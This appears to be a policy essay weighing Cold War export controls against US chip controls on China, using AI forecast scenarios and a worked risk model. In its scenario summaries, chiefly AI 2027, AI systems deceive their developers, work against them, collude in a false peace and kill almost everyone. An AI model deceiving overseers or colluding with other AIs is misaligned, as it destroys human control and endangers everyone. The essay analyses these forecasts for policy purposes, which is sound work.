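In 1980 the KGB told an executive of a Japanese trading company in Moscow that it wanted machines for making large ships' propellers. Toshiba Machine, part of the Toshiba group, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg, a company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control equipment. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. A former employee of the trading company reported the sale, which became a public scandal in 1987.

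Toshiba's machines cost about $17 million, and politicians in Washington put the damage at $30 billion. Merton explains in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that this figure rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. He calls the claim hyperbolic. The Soviet navy had also begun launching quieter submarines in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, so the sale probably sped up an improvement that was already under way.

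Quieter Soviet submarines were a military loss for the West, but they didn't necessarily make nuclear war more likely. A quiet submarine carrying nuclear missiles can survive a surprise attack, so its owner has less reason to fire first in a crisis. A quiet attack submarine can hunt the other side's missile submarines, which has the opposite effect. So whether a technology ban makes war more or less likely depends on what the buyer would have built.

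### How much time the controls bought

| Assessment | Finding |
|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of the Pentagon's export control effort, 1978 | Controls on electronics contributed to a US lead of two to five years |
| Pentagon, from the Farewell documents | Soviet acquisitions cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s |
| CIA, 1986 | The Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind; export controls were "possibly" a factor |
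| National Academies, 1987 | The Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not seem to be catching up |

The CIA's estimate of the gap is nearly twice the Pentagon's for about the same date. Estimating how much of the gap the controls caused is even harder than estimating its size, because it requires knowing how Soviet industry would have done without them.

Many analysts blame the Soviet economy for most of the lag. Factory managers had to meet output quotas, and installing new equipment could make them miss those quotas. Merton describes a 1975 survey which found that 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the early embargo did little to weaken the bloc's economy or its armed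 forces. Philip Hanson, writing in 1981, thought the controls were "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that CoCom worked, for all intents and purposes, although officials complained about enforcement throughout.

A reasonable reading of these assessments is that Western controls added a few years to the Soviet technology lag. The estimate can't be much more precise because none of the assessments compares the Soviet Union with a similar country that could buy Western technology freely.

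The National Academies had the best access to evidence. Their panel received classified briefings, visited 11 countries, studied 1,618 licence applications and surveyed 170 companies. Several members had worked in defence or intelligence, which gave the findings extra weight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. About 90 per cent of individual applications were for exports to non-communist countries, and only 13 per cent involved very sensitive goods. More than half of the companies said they had lost sales because of the controls.

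The panel wanted shorter control lists that all the allies would enforce. It found that copying a dense chip was generally unproductive for Soviet engineers, while even a few manufacturing machines could help them make large quantities of other equipment. This supports prioritizing controls on chipmaking machines over controls on chips. But the panel was considering chips as things to copy. China wants AI chips mainly to use them, so a finished chip is worth more to China than it was to Soviet engineers trying to copy it.

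### Did denial change the arms race?

| Period | Technology controls | Weapons and arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–53 | CoCom starts work; its lists grow during the Korean War | Both countries test hydrogen bombs |
| 1954–68 | Members cut the lists in 1954 and 1958 | Both build long-range missiles; they sign a partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 |
| 1969–79 | Exceptions reach thousands a year | They sign SALT I and the ABM Treaty in 1972 and SALT II in 1979 |
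| 1980–84 | Exceptions for the Soviet Union stop; enforcement tightens | The Senate never ratifies SALT II; Moscow walks out of missile talks in 1983 |
| 1985–91 | Controls stay tight until 1990 | They sign the INF Treaty in 1987 and START in 1991 |

The SALT agreements limited long-range nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, the INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles, and START cut long-range arsenals.

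In the 1970s and early 1980s, arms control advanced when trade grew and stalled when the West restricted it, but the restrictions needn't have caused the breakdown. The invasion of Afghanistan led Washington both to stop granting exceptions to the export controls and to shelve SALT II. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed the INF Treaty in the year of the Toshiba scandal, which counts against the idea that arms control depends on trade. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 did more to bring about the treaty than any change in CoCom's lists.

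The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 12,000 warheads in 1970 to 30,000 in 1980 and 40,000 in 1986, through the loosest years of Western technology controls and some of the tightest. It could grow because the Soviet Union already knew how to make warheads and did not need the newest Western computers to build more.

The controls had more chance of affecting the quality of weapons. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened missile silo is roughly proportional to

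(explosive yield)^(2/3) ÷ (typical miss distance)^2

If poor guidance doubles the miss distance, the warhead needs eight times the yield to make up for it. Soviet missiles were large enough to carry very powerful warheads, so weaker electronics delayed a threat to American silos without preventing it. The Nixon administration also relaxed the controls by letting an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno say these machines probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

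None of this rules out a spiral. Soviet leaders did respond to American weapons, but there is much less evidence that they built more weapons because of CoCom.

### What the United States did with its lead

In 1970 the United States deployed the first missile carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. The Soviet Union was about five years behind. The United States could have used that time to seek a ban on these warheads, but it kept deploying them, and SALT I did not limit them. When the Soviet Union caught up, its larger missiles could carry more warheads than American ones, and American officials began to fear a Soviet first strike on their silos.

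In the late 1970s the Pentagon used its lead in electronics to build guided weapons and stealth aircraft, to offset the Soviet bloc's advantage in tanks and soldiers. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. The Pentagon could reasonably see both as responses to Soviet strength, but a government that fears its rival will find such a use for almost any lead. Trump gives the same reason for rejecting an AI slowdown.

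The United States also showed restraint at times. It was ahead in missile defence when it signed the ABM Treaty, and Moscow signed partly because it worried about that lead. A technical lead can therefore help secure an agreement if the leader is prepared to give up some of it. State Department officials sometimes favoured easing export controls in return for arms control, according to Lind and Mastanduno, though companies complained that using trade this way made contracts unreliable.

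The best precedent for sharing safety work is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 an American official described the idea in public, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. Locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer, and explaining the principle did not help anyone build a better bomb. Some AI safety methods may be similarly safe to share, but others also make the model more useful.

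Weiss views denial more favourably. He argues that losing access to stolen technology, together with Reagan's military build-up, helped convince Soviet leaders by 1987 that they could no longer compete. On his account, denial helped end the arms race by making one side give up. But he also mentions falling oil prices and an economy that was already failing, so the controls were at most part of the cause. The arms race also ended only after nearly forty years of nuclear rivalry, including 1983, when Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack.

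### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Soviet Union under CoCom | China under the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Civilian demand | Planners put military industry first | Companies buy AI chips to serve millions of customers |
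| What smugglers need to bring in | Often one sample to copy | Hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Suppliers | Several competing countries by the 1980s | One company for the best lithography machines and one for most advanced chips |

The comparison holds best for allied disputes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* stresses that controls work only if every producer complies. Washington has again claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology. It now has to persuade allies that would lose far more trade than CoCom's members did, and it has no committee through which they all tighten controls on the same day.

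CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that controls often lead other countries to develop replacements, and China is also better placed to do this than the Soviet Union was. Factories there often failed to use the technology Soviet spies obtained, while Chinese companies have gone from absorbing foreign technology to leading the world in batteries and solar panels.

The need for large quantities of chips makes Washington's controls easier to enforce. Lind and Mastanduno note that smugglers can carry enough chips for a supercomputer in small boxes, but that means thousands of chips, and the largest AI training runs use a hundred thousand or more. Smugglers have brought in chips on that scale, but they needed shell companies and data centres abroad, which are easier to detect than small boxes. Washington also has fewer companies to watch than in the 1980s, because there are so few suppliers.

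The biggest difference is how fast the technology improves. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years during the late Cold War, so the eight-to-nine-year gap the CIA estimated equaled about four doublings. The computing power used to train frontier models doubles about every five months, so a seven-month American lead equals fewer than one and a half. Negotiators also have much less time. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and at today's rate the computing power used to train a frontier model would grow more than fiftyfold during talks of that length.

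## Use scenario forecasts without mistaking them for evidence

Nobody can yet compare fears about AI with what happened, as historians can with Cold War fears. Forecasters therefore write scenarios, which are stories about how events could unfold and when. Several of the best-known scenarios depend on what China does when it runs short of chips.

### What a story can and cannot do

The claim that a lead provides time for safety leaves out who decides to stop, what they do with the time and what China does meanwhile. Anyone writing a scenario in which the claim comes true has to specify all three. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny". It argues that most AI policy proposals fail, because people who try to write a plausible story in which their proposal works find that it has worse side effects or a smaller chance of success than they thought.

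Writing down the steps in a scenario doesn't show that they will happen. Each extra detail makes a story more convincing, but also less likely, because one more thing has to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

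Some authors test their scenarios with tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 of these exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Researchers could study export controls in the same way by running the same game many times, half with the controls and half without, and comparing how often the team playing China pools its chips, threatens Taiwan or asks for a deal. The results would show what the players think Chinese leaders would do, which is weak evidence of how those leaders would act if none of the players knows any of them.

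### AI 2027: China pools its chips and steals a model

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, a chip shortage has left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute and models about six months behind. China's leader responds by starting to merge the country's AI research into a single collective. More than 80 per cent of new chips go to a protected zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and some officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours.

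The stolen model brings China closer, but DeepCent has too few chips to make full use of it. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Washington tightens the chip controls again. Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, while Chinese diplomats ask for an arms control treaty without success.

This response depends on the assumption that AI soon does most AI research, so that a few months' lead can decide the military balance. Both governments in the story come to believe this. If Beijing didn't, it would have much less reason to put its chips in one place or to risk a war over TSMC's factories.

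In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers warn in a September 2027 internal memo that the company's newest model seems to be working against them. The memo leaks in October, and the story then splits into two versions. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

- Race ending: China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans see no reason to stop while they are winning. The two countries' AIs, neither of which is loyal to its makers, later arrange a false peace and kill almost everyone in 2030.
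- Slowdown ending: OpenBrain shuts the model down and loses its lead. The president then hands it most of the chips of its American rivals, which gives it five times DeepCent's compute. China considers going to war to get a mutual slowdown. In July 2028 the American AI, which is loyal, secretly bargains with the disloyal Chinese one and gets most of the resources in space.

Supporters and critics of denial can both cite *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the compute gap lets OpenBrain recover after it slows down. But the same gap helps push Beijing towards war and makes DeepCent careless. DeepCent suspects its own model is deceptive, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a safety method that takes little time, and the method fails.

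### Two accounts of a lead as a safety buffer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in AI provides a buffer. He wrote that a two-year lead instead of a two-month one could be decisive, because the leader could spend part of it on safety. He expected China to respond by stealing American secrets and by building chips and power plants on an enormous scale. In his account, this response depends on Beijing recognising how important AI is and on American companies guarding their secrets badly. He wanted a US government project to get so far ahead that China would accept a deal.

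Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls and curbed distillation. When American developers release a much stronger model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has loosened the controls or left the gaps in them open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them more widely than America uses its own, strengthens its hacking forces and sells cheap data centres abroad.

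The second version is close to the present situation, in which Chinese models trail by six to nine months. The first requires a much larger gap than anyone has measured. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Today it has seven times as much and a lead of about seven months, or 2.5 months for each doubling. At that rate, an 11-fold ratio would give a lead of 2.5 × log2(11), or a little under nine months. The rest of the claimed 12 to 24 months would have to come mainly from stopping distillation, which Chhabra estimates would have made the lead 12 to 18 months. The claim therefore depends on stopping distillation at least as much as on restricting chips.

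China is strangely passive in Anthropic's first scenario. It stays behind, and the American advantage deters it from aggression. The Chinese government doesn't ban mineral exports, pool the country's chips or consider moving against Taiwan. Anthropic assumes that China is close to the US only because of smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and that Washington can stop all three without provoking much of a response.

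Anthropic warns that companies in a close race would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing. But in its scenario, it explains how to avoid Chinese domination more fully than how to prevent an accident. It doesn't say how long American developers would delay a dangerous model if they were two years ahead.

Anthropic also expects a large lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a three-month lead is enough to make the Americans refuse a deal. The two scenarios differ over what the leading country wants, and we can't settle that by counting chips.

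### AI 2040: make a deal, or race without one

The AI Futures Project's next long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends a way out of the race. In its main plan, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the joint regulation of AI the plan's linchpin.

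Each country would enforce the deal by keeping the other's data centres within reach. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and that the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. A country that caught its rival cheating could stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centres.

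Under Plan A, the US gives up most of its compute lead. According to Forethought, the US share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. In the scenario, China cooperates because both governments have come to fear losing control of AI and can check what the other is doing. The scenario depends more on that shared fear than on any other assumption.

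*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes Plan B, in which the United States slows China without its agreement. The United States would build a lead of at least a year, sabotaging Chinese projects if necessary, and use the lead for automated safety research. Marsh thinks it is unclear how such a race would end. China could respond by escalating towards war, the two countries could make a deal later, when China would have more chips that nobody had counted, or the United States could use its AI to impose its will on China.

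Chip controls fit naturally into Plan B, but Marsh leaves them out of his main recommendations because people at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether they do more good than harm. The controls make a race go worse for China, which gives Beijing a stronger reason to want a deal and Washington a weaker one. They improve the chances of a deal if Washington is keen and Beijing is reluctant, and reduce them if the reverse is true. The positions Xi and Trump took in Shenzhen look more like the second case.

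### Objections to Plan A

Forethought, a research organisation, worries about what happens if the deal breaks down. Plan A pauses improvements in AI software but lets the world's stock of compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

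*AI 2040* recognises this problem and answers it with the threat to destroy data centres. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return, along with many of the factories and robots that depend on them. It might still lose the race, because the Americans could have copied their improved model to a safe place. Plan A needs a country to attack despite the fear of losing everything, which is the fear that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence.

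Forethought leans towards limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, because a government would find it easier to add data centres later than to demolish them. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that researchers can probably make large models that reason in readable English safer than small, efficient ones that don't. Forethought is not sure which approach is better.

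Forethought also objects that Plan A strengthens China. If the deal failed and neither side destroyed anything, China would have half as much compute as the United States rather than a tenth, and it would have all the published methods. Someone who fears Chinese domination most should give this objection a lot of weight. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

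Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a story cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that they put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. The authors reply that Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. That is reasonable, but it means the story is not evidence that China would accept the deal.

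### When the follower threatens sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that neither country could safely race for superintelligence, because its rival would attack the project before it succeeded. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and power facilities among the expected methods of attack, and breaks the argument into claims that can be tested separately.

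If the argument is right, a long lead isn't much of a safety buffer. China would become more likely to attack as the United States pulled ahead, and chip controls would bring an attack closer by leaving China no chance of catching up. The threat of attack might also hold the leader back without a treaty. For that to happen, Beijing would have to notice in time that an American project was close to success, be able to damage it seriously, and be willing to risk retaliation. Each of these is hard to predict, and noticing in time is harder because AI companies already keep some of their best models secret.

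The leader can use sabotage as well. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent, and later by 40. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS published a report suggesting strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so the original proposal may be more cautious.

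### Predictions and events up to December 2026

*AI 2027* is the only one of these scenarios with many predictions that have already come due.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026: China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | About 10%, according to Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026: Chinese models are about six months behind | Six to nine months |
| Mid-2026: China relies partly on smuggled chips | They made up about a third of its compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI |
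| Mid-2026: Chinese-made chips are about three years behind | Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's from 2022 |
| Mid-2026: Beijing starts merging AI research into one collective | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others still compete |
| Mid-2026: almost half of China's compute works for the collective | One of China's largest sites has about 4% of the country's compute |
| August 2027: Washington tightens the chip controls | It allowed H200 sales in January 2026, then tightened other rules in May and November |

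The 4 per cent is a rough estimate of the share of China's compute at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and China's total was about 2 million if smuggled chips equal to 660,000 H100s made up a third of it.

The first three predictions did well, but they mostly continued trends already visible in April 2025. AI Futures Project says that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 rest largely on extending such trends and that its uncertainty grows substantially after that. The predictions about pooling required a decision by China's leaders and have failed so far. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips instead of gathering every chip it could get. China's later moves in the story depend on the decision to pool.

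The events in AI 2027 could still happen, but later than the scenario predicts. Its authors have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, the theft of model weights doesn't happen until February 2027.

Anthropic's paper is too recent to judge. The November 2026 rule partly closes one gap Anthropic complained about, but no published measurement yet puts the American lead near 12 months. It is also too early to judge *AI 2040*, because the deal in its scenario happens in 2029.

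### Change one assumption and follow it through

Readers can learn more from a scenario by changing one assumption and working out what else has to change. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stops using its dangerous model in October 2027 and has a safe one of roughly equal ability about three months later, in January 2028. The table keeps that delay fixed and varies the lead over China, assuming that China's pace stays the same.

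| Lead when the company slows down | Lead three months later |
|---|---|
| 2 months (*AI 2027*) | None |
| 3 to 5 months (late 2026 without the controls) | 0 to 2 months |
| 7 months (late 2026) | 4 months |
| 12 to 24 months (Anthropic's first version) | 9 to 21 months |

With today's lead, the company could take the detour and stay clearly ahead. Without the two to four months that the controls may account for, it would end up level or slightly ahead. This is the best case for the controls in the story. Today's lead would also probably change the vote, since the argument against slowing down was that DeepCent was only two months behind.

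But the three months are made up. If making the model safe took two years, none of these leads would be long enough, and the AI Futures Project thinks the real work would take many years. A reader who wants to know whether the controls give enough time therefore needs to vary the time spent on safety as well as the lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes a similar comparison with guesses about the risk of an AI takeover, from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety, a range that includes today's gap with China.

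China also has more reason to seek a treaty, steal a model or threaten Taiwan when it is seven months behind than when it is two months behind. If its spies copy the best US model, most of the US lead disappears even with chip controls in place, although a shortage of chips still limits how many copies China can run.

Other scenarios change different assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* puts two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. A three-month detour would then give one of them the lead, however far ahead of China OpenBrain was. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* considers a war that cuts off Taiwan's chips and leaves the United States and China with about the same amount of compute. Neither country then has a lead that gives it time to respond when its AI turns out to be misaligned. Export controls are meant to protect the US lead,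 but they could eliminate it if they make such a war more likely.

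## Weigh a specific proposal with numbers

A control that lengthens America's lead can still make AI more dangerous if developers spend too little of the extra time on safety. In the worked example below, the lead grows by six months, and the control increases the danger if developers spend less than about 17 per cent of that time on safety. The example's numbers are invented, and readers can replace them with their own.

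### The inputs and the formula

- Lead added: how many more months ahead American developers are than they would be under the policy that would replace the control.
- Share spent: how much of that added time goes to safety. If developers would delay a model by one month without the control and by two with it, only the second month counts.
- Baseline risk: the chance of an AI catastrophe without the control.
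- Monthly reduction: how much of the remaining risk each month of safety work removes.
- Added risk: the percentage points of danger that the control creates by worsening the rivalry, making Chinese developers more careless or weakening American leverage.

The benefit of the control, in percentage points, is

baseline risk × (1 − exp(−monthly reduction × months spent))

Suppose the baseline risk is 20 per cent, each month of safety work removes about 5 per cent of the remaining risk, and the control adds six months of lead and 1 percentage point of other risk. The benefit in percentage points is then 20 × (1 − exp(−0.05 × months of the lead spent on safety work)).

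| Share of the lead spent on safety | Months spent | Benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points more dangerous |
| 17% | 1.0 | 1.0 points | None |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.8 points | 1.8 points safer |
| 100% | 6.0 | 5.2 points | 4.2 points safer |

The break-even share is

−ln(1 − added risk ÷ baseline risk) ÷ (monthly reduction × lead added)

This table changes one input at a time.

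| Change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The control adds 3 months of lead instead of 6 | 34% |
| Each month removes 2% of the risk instead of 5% | 43% |
| Each month removes 10% | 9% |
| The control adds 2 points of other risk instead of 1 | 35% |
| Baseline risk is 10% instead of 20% | 35% |
| Baseline risk is 40% | 8% |

According to the last row, people who think AI is very dangerous should accept a control more readily, provided the added risk stays at 1 point. If the added risk comes from Chinese developers taking less care, it probably grows with the baseline.

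### Where to get the inputs

The chip controls as a whole seem to have added two to four months of lead, which puts the break-even share between 26 and 51 per cent. American developers have so far spent a far smaller share of their lead. But a control can be worth having even if it will probably do harm. Suppose developers will most likely spend 10 per cent of a six-month gain, but Congress might pass a law that makes them spend 50 per cent. The control would then break even if that law had about a 19 per cent chance of passing.

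The monthly reduction in risk is the hardest input to estimate. Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk falls from 75 to 7 per cent. Spread over the ten years his Plan A allows, that averages 2 per cent a month, though part of the fall comes from greater effort rather than more time. Gan's model of a 12-month American pause implies about 8.5 per cent a month if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, but about 0.4 per cent if China builds the same system anyway. At the lower rate, spending all six months on safety would remove half a percentage point of risk, which is less than the control adds.

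The added risk is easier to judge in parts. There is no good evidence yet that scarce chips make Chinese developers less careful, so that part of the risk could be close to zero. Rivalry has so far mostly led to restrictions on minerals, but it could become much worse. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race.

The effect on a future agreement may be the largest part of the risk a control adds. Marsh thinks a deal between the United States and China would at least halve the existential risk, compared with a race in which the United States builds a lead and uses it for safety work. If the risk in that race were 20 per cent, halving it would remove 10 percentage points. A control that made a deal 10 percentage points less likely would therefore add 1 point of risk, as much as the total added risk in the example. If the control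 made Beijing keener to negotiate and a deal more likely, this effect would reduce the risk.

### Four options

| Option | Lead | Rivalry | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips a generation behind | Shrinks, depending on how many China buys | May ease, though past offers brought little goodwill | Lasts only if Beijing lets companies depend on the chips |
| Close remote access | Grows within a year or so | Beijing has threatened countermeasures | Gives up the ability to switch off rented chips |
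| Tighten equipment controls | Grows slowly, over several years | Risks retaliation and disputes with allies | Lasts longer, unless Chinese toolmakers catch up |
| Offer relief for verified limits | Shrinks | Should ease if Beijing believes the offer | Exchanged for limits on AI |

The first three options let American developers decide how much of the lead to give up for safety. The fourth could instead require both countries to slow down.

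#### Sell chips a generation behind

Since January 2026, Washington has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials had earlier considered everything from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to "overwhelm" Huawei, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. The administration's argument is "strategic obsolescence", which Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* explains as selling powerful but outdated chips while keeping the best ones at home.

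The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that what matters most is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200s or several million. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits sales of each product to China to half the number shipped for US use. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that this limit would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

By a rough calculation, selling Chinese companies chips equal to 900,000 H100s would shorten America's lead by about three weeks, and selling them 3 million would shorten it by about two months. This assumes that they already own the equivalent of 4 million H100s at the end of 2026, so another 900,000 would increase their computing power by 0.29 doublings. It also assumes that each doubling reduces the lead by 2.5 months, since America's seven-fold compute advantage currently goes with a seven-month lead. With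 the example's other inputs, refusing to sell the 900,000 chips is worth less than 0.1 points if developers spend 10 per cent of the time on safety, and 0.4 points if they spend half. Refusing to sell 3 million is worth 0.2 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

Published estimates of the stakes vary widely. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that China doesn't need H200s to compete because it already has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and a surplus at home. That share is far above Epoch AI's estimate of 10 per cent for AI compute, perhaps because ITIF's figure includes ordinary data centres. IFP estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times as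 much, though it would reach the low end only if Chinese companies bought on a scale that Beijing has so far discouraged.

A rule that allows chips "a generation behind" can also become more generous over time. *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* objects that American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones, so a fixed 18-month delay would eventually allow sales of Blackwell chips that no Chinese company plans to match this decade. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, to keep the American advantage fixed rather than maximize it. Huawei's planned 960 chip should be about as fast as an H200, so once it is on sale this rule might allow H200 sales but not Blackwell ones, though the government would still have to limit the quantity.

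#### Close remote access

This option could affect the best Chinese models more than one would expect from national totals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. If the November rule limited Chinese compute to doubling in 2027 while American compute grew 3.3-fold, it would add about 1.8 months to the model lead at the rate used above. That is close to the effect of refusing to sell 3 million H200s.

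In return, Washington gives up chips it could have ordered switched off in a crisis and loses a way to see what Chinese developers are doing. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because American authorities can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. That makes Chinese use of data centres on American soil, the rule's biggest remaining gap, less worrying. A government that cared more about leverage than about the lead might keep that gap open and require the operators to report what their tenants do.

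Congress may close this gap instead. The Remote Access Security Act would authorise restrictions on remote access to controlled chips, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and could cover chips that never leave the United States.

#### Tighten equipment controls

CNAS (2026) calls it "shortsighted" to focus only on chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years, because chipmaking machines determine how many chips China can produce for years to come. But China can keep using the machines it already has, so a ban on new ones adds little lead at first. For someone who expects the most dangerous period to begin in 2028, most of the lead from a ban would come too late to count. The MATCH Act could work faster because it would limit maintenance and parts for machines already in Chinese factories. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment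 Controls to Maintenance* (2026) describes these limits.

Two reports from the think tank CSIS disagree about the cost. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that Chinese chipmakers are replacing American tools with Chinese and other foreign ones, which takes away revenue that American toolmakers would have spent on research. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says that Beijing was already supporting its toolmakers, including Naura, which received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. It adds that China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls. This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, since governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to copy.

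Both reports could be right, because American toolmakers can lose customers while Chinese factories still make fewer AI chips than they otherwise would. The number of chips matters more than the toolmakers' revenue in judging the danger.

#### Offer relief for verified limits

The United States loses less by trading away some of its lead if developers would have spent little of that time on safety. Suppose relief from the controls shortens the lead by three months and a deal would be worth 10 points of benefit. If developers would have spent 10 per cent of those months on safety, the United States gives up 0.3 points, so offering relief breaks even if it makes a deal 3 percentage points more likely. If they would have spent half, the offer has to make a deal about 14 percentage points more likely.

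*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement along these lines, under which countries could buy the best chips if they gave verifiable assurances. It acknowledges that China might find the proposal antagonistic but notes that the current controls don't let China gain access by giving such assurances.

Verification is the main practical obstacle. Export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop a buyer from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls themselves provide no way to do any of this. Marsh suggests starting with a registry of who owns large AI chips and where they are. He would also fund equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train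 new ones, so companies could keep earning money during a pause.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising *AI 2040*, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project objects that limits on large data centres don't stop researchers from finding a method that needs far fewer chips. The scenario's plan does try to slow such research, but algorithms are harder to track than data centres.

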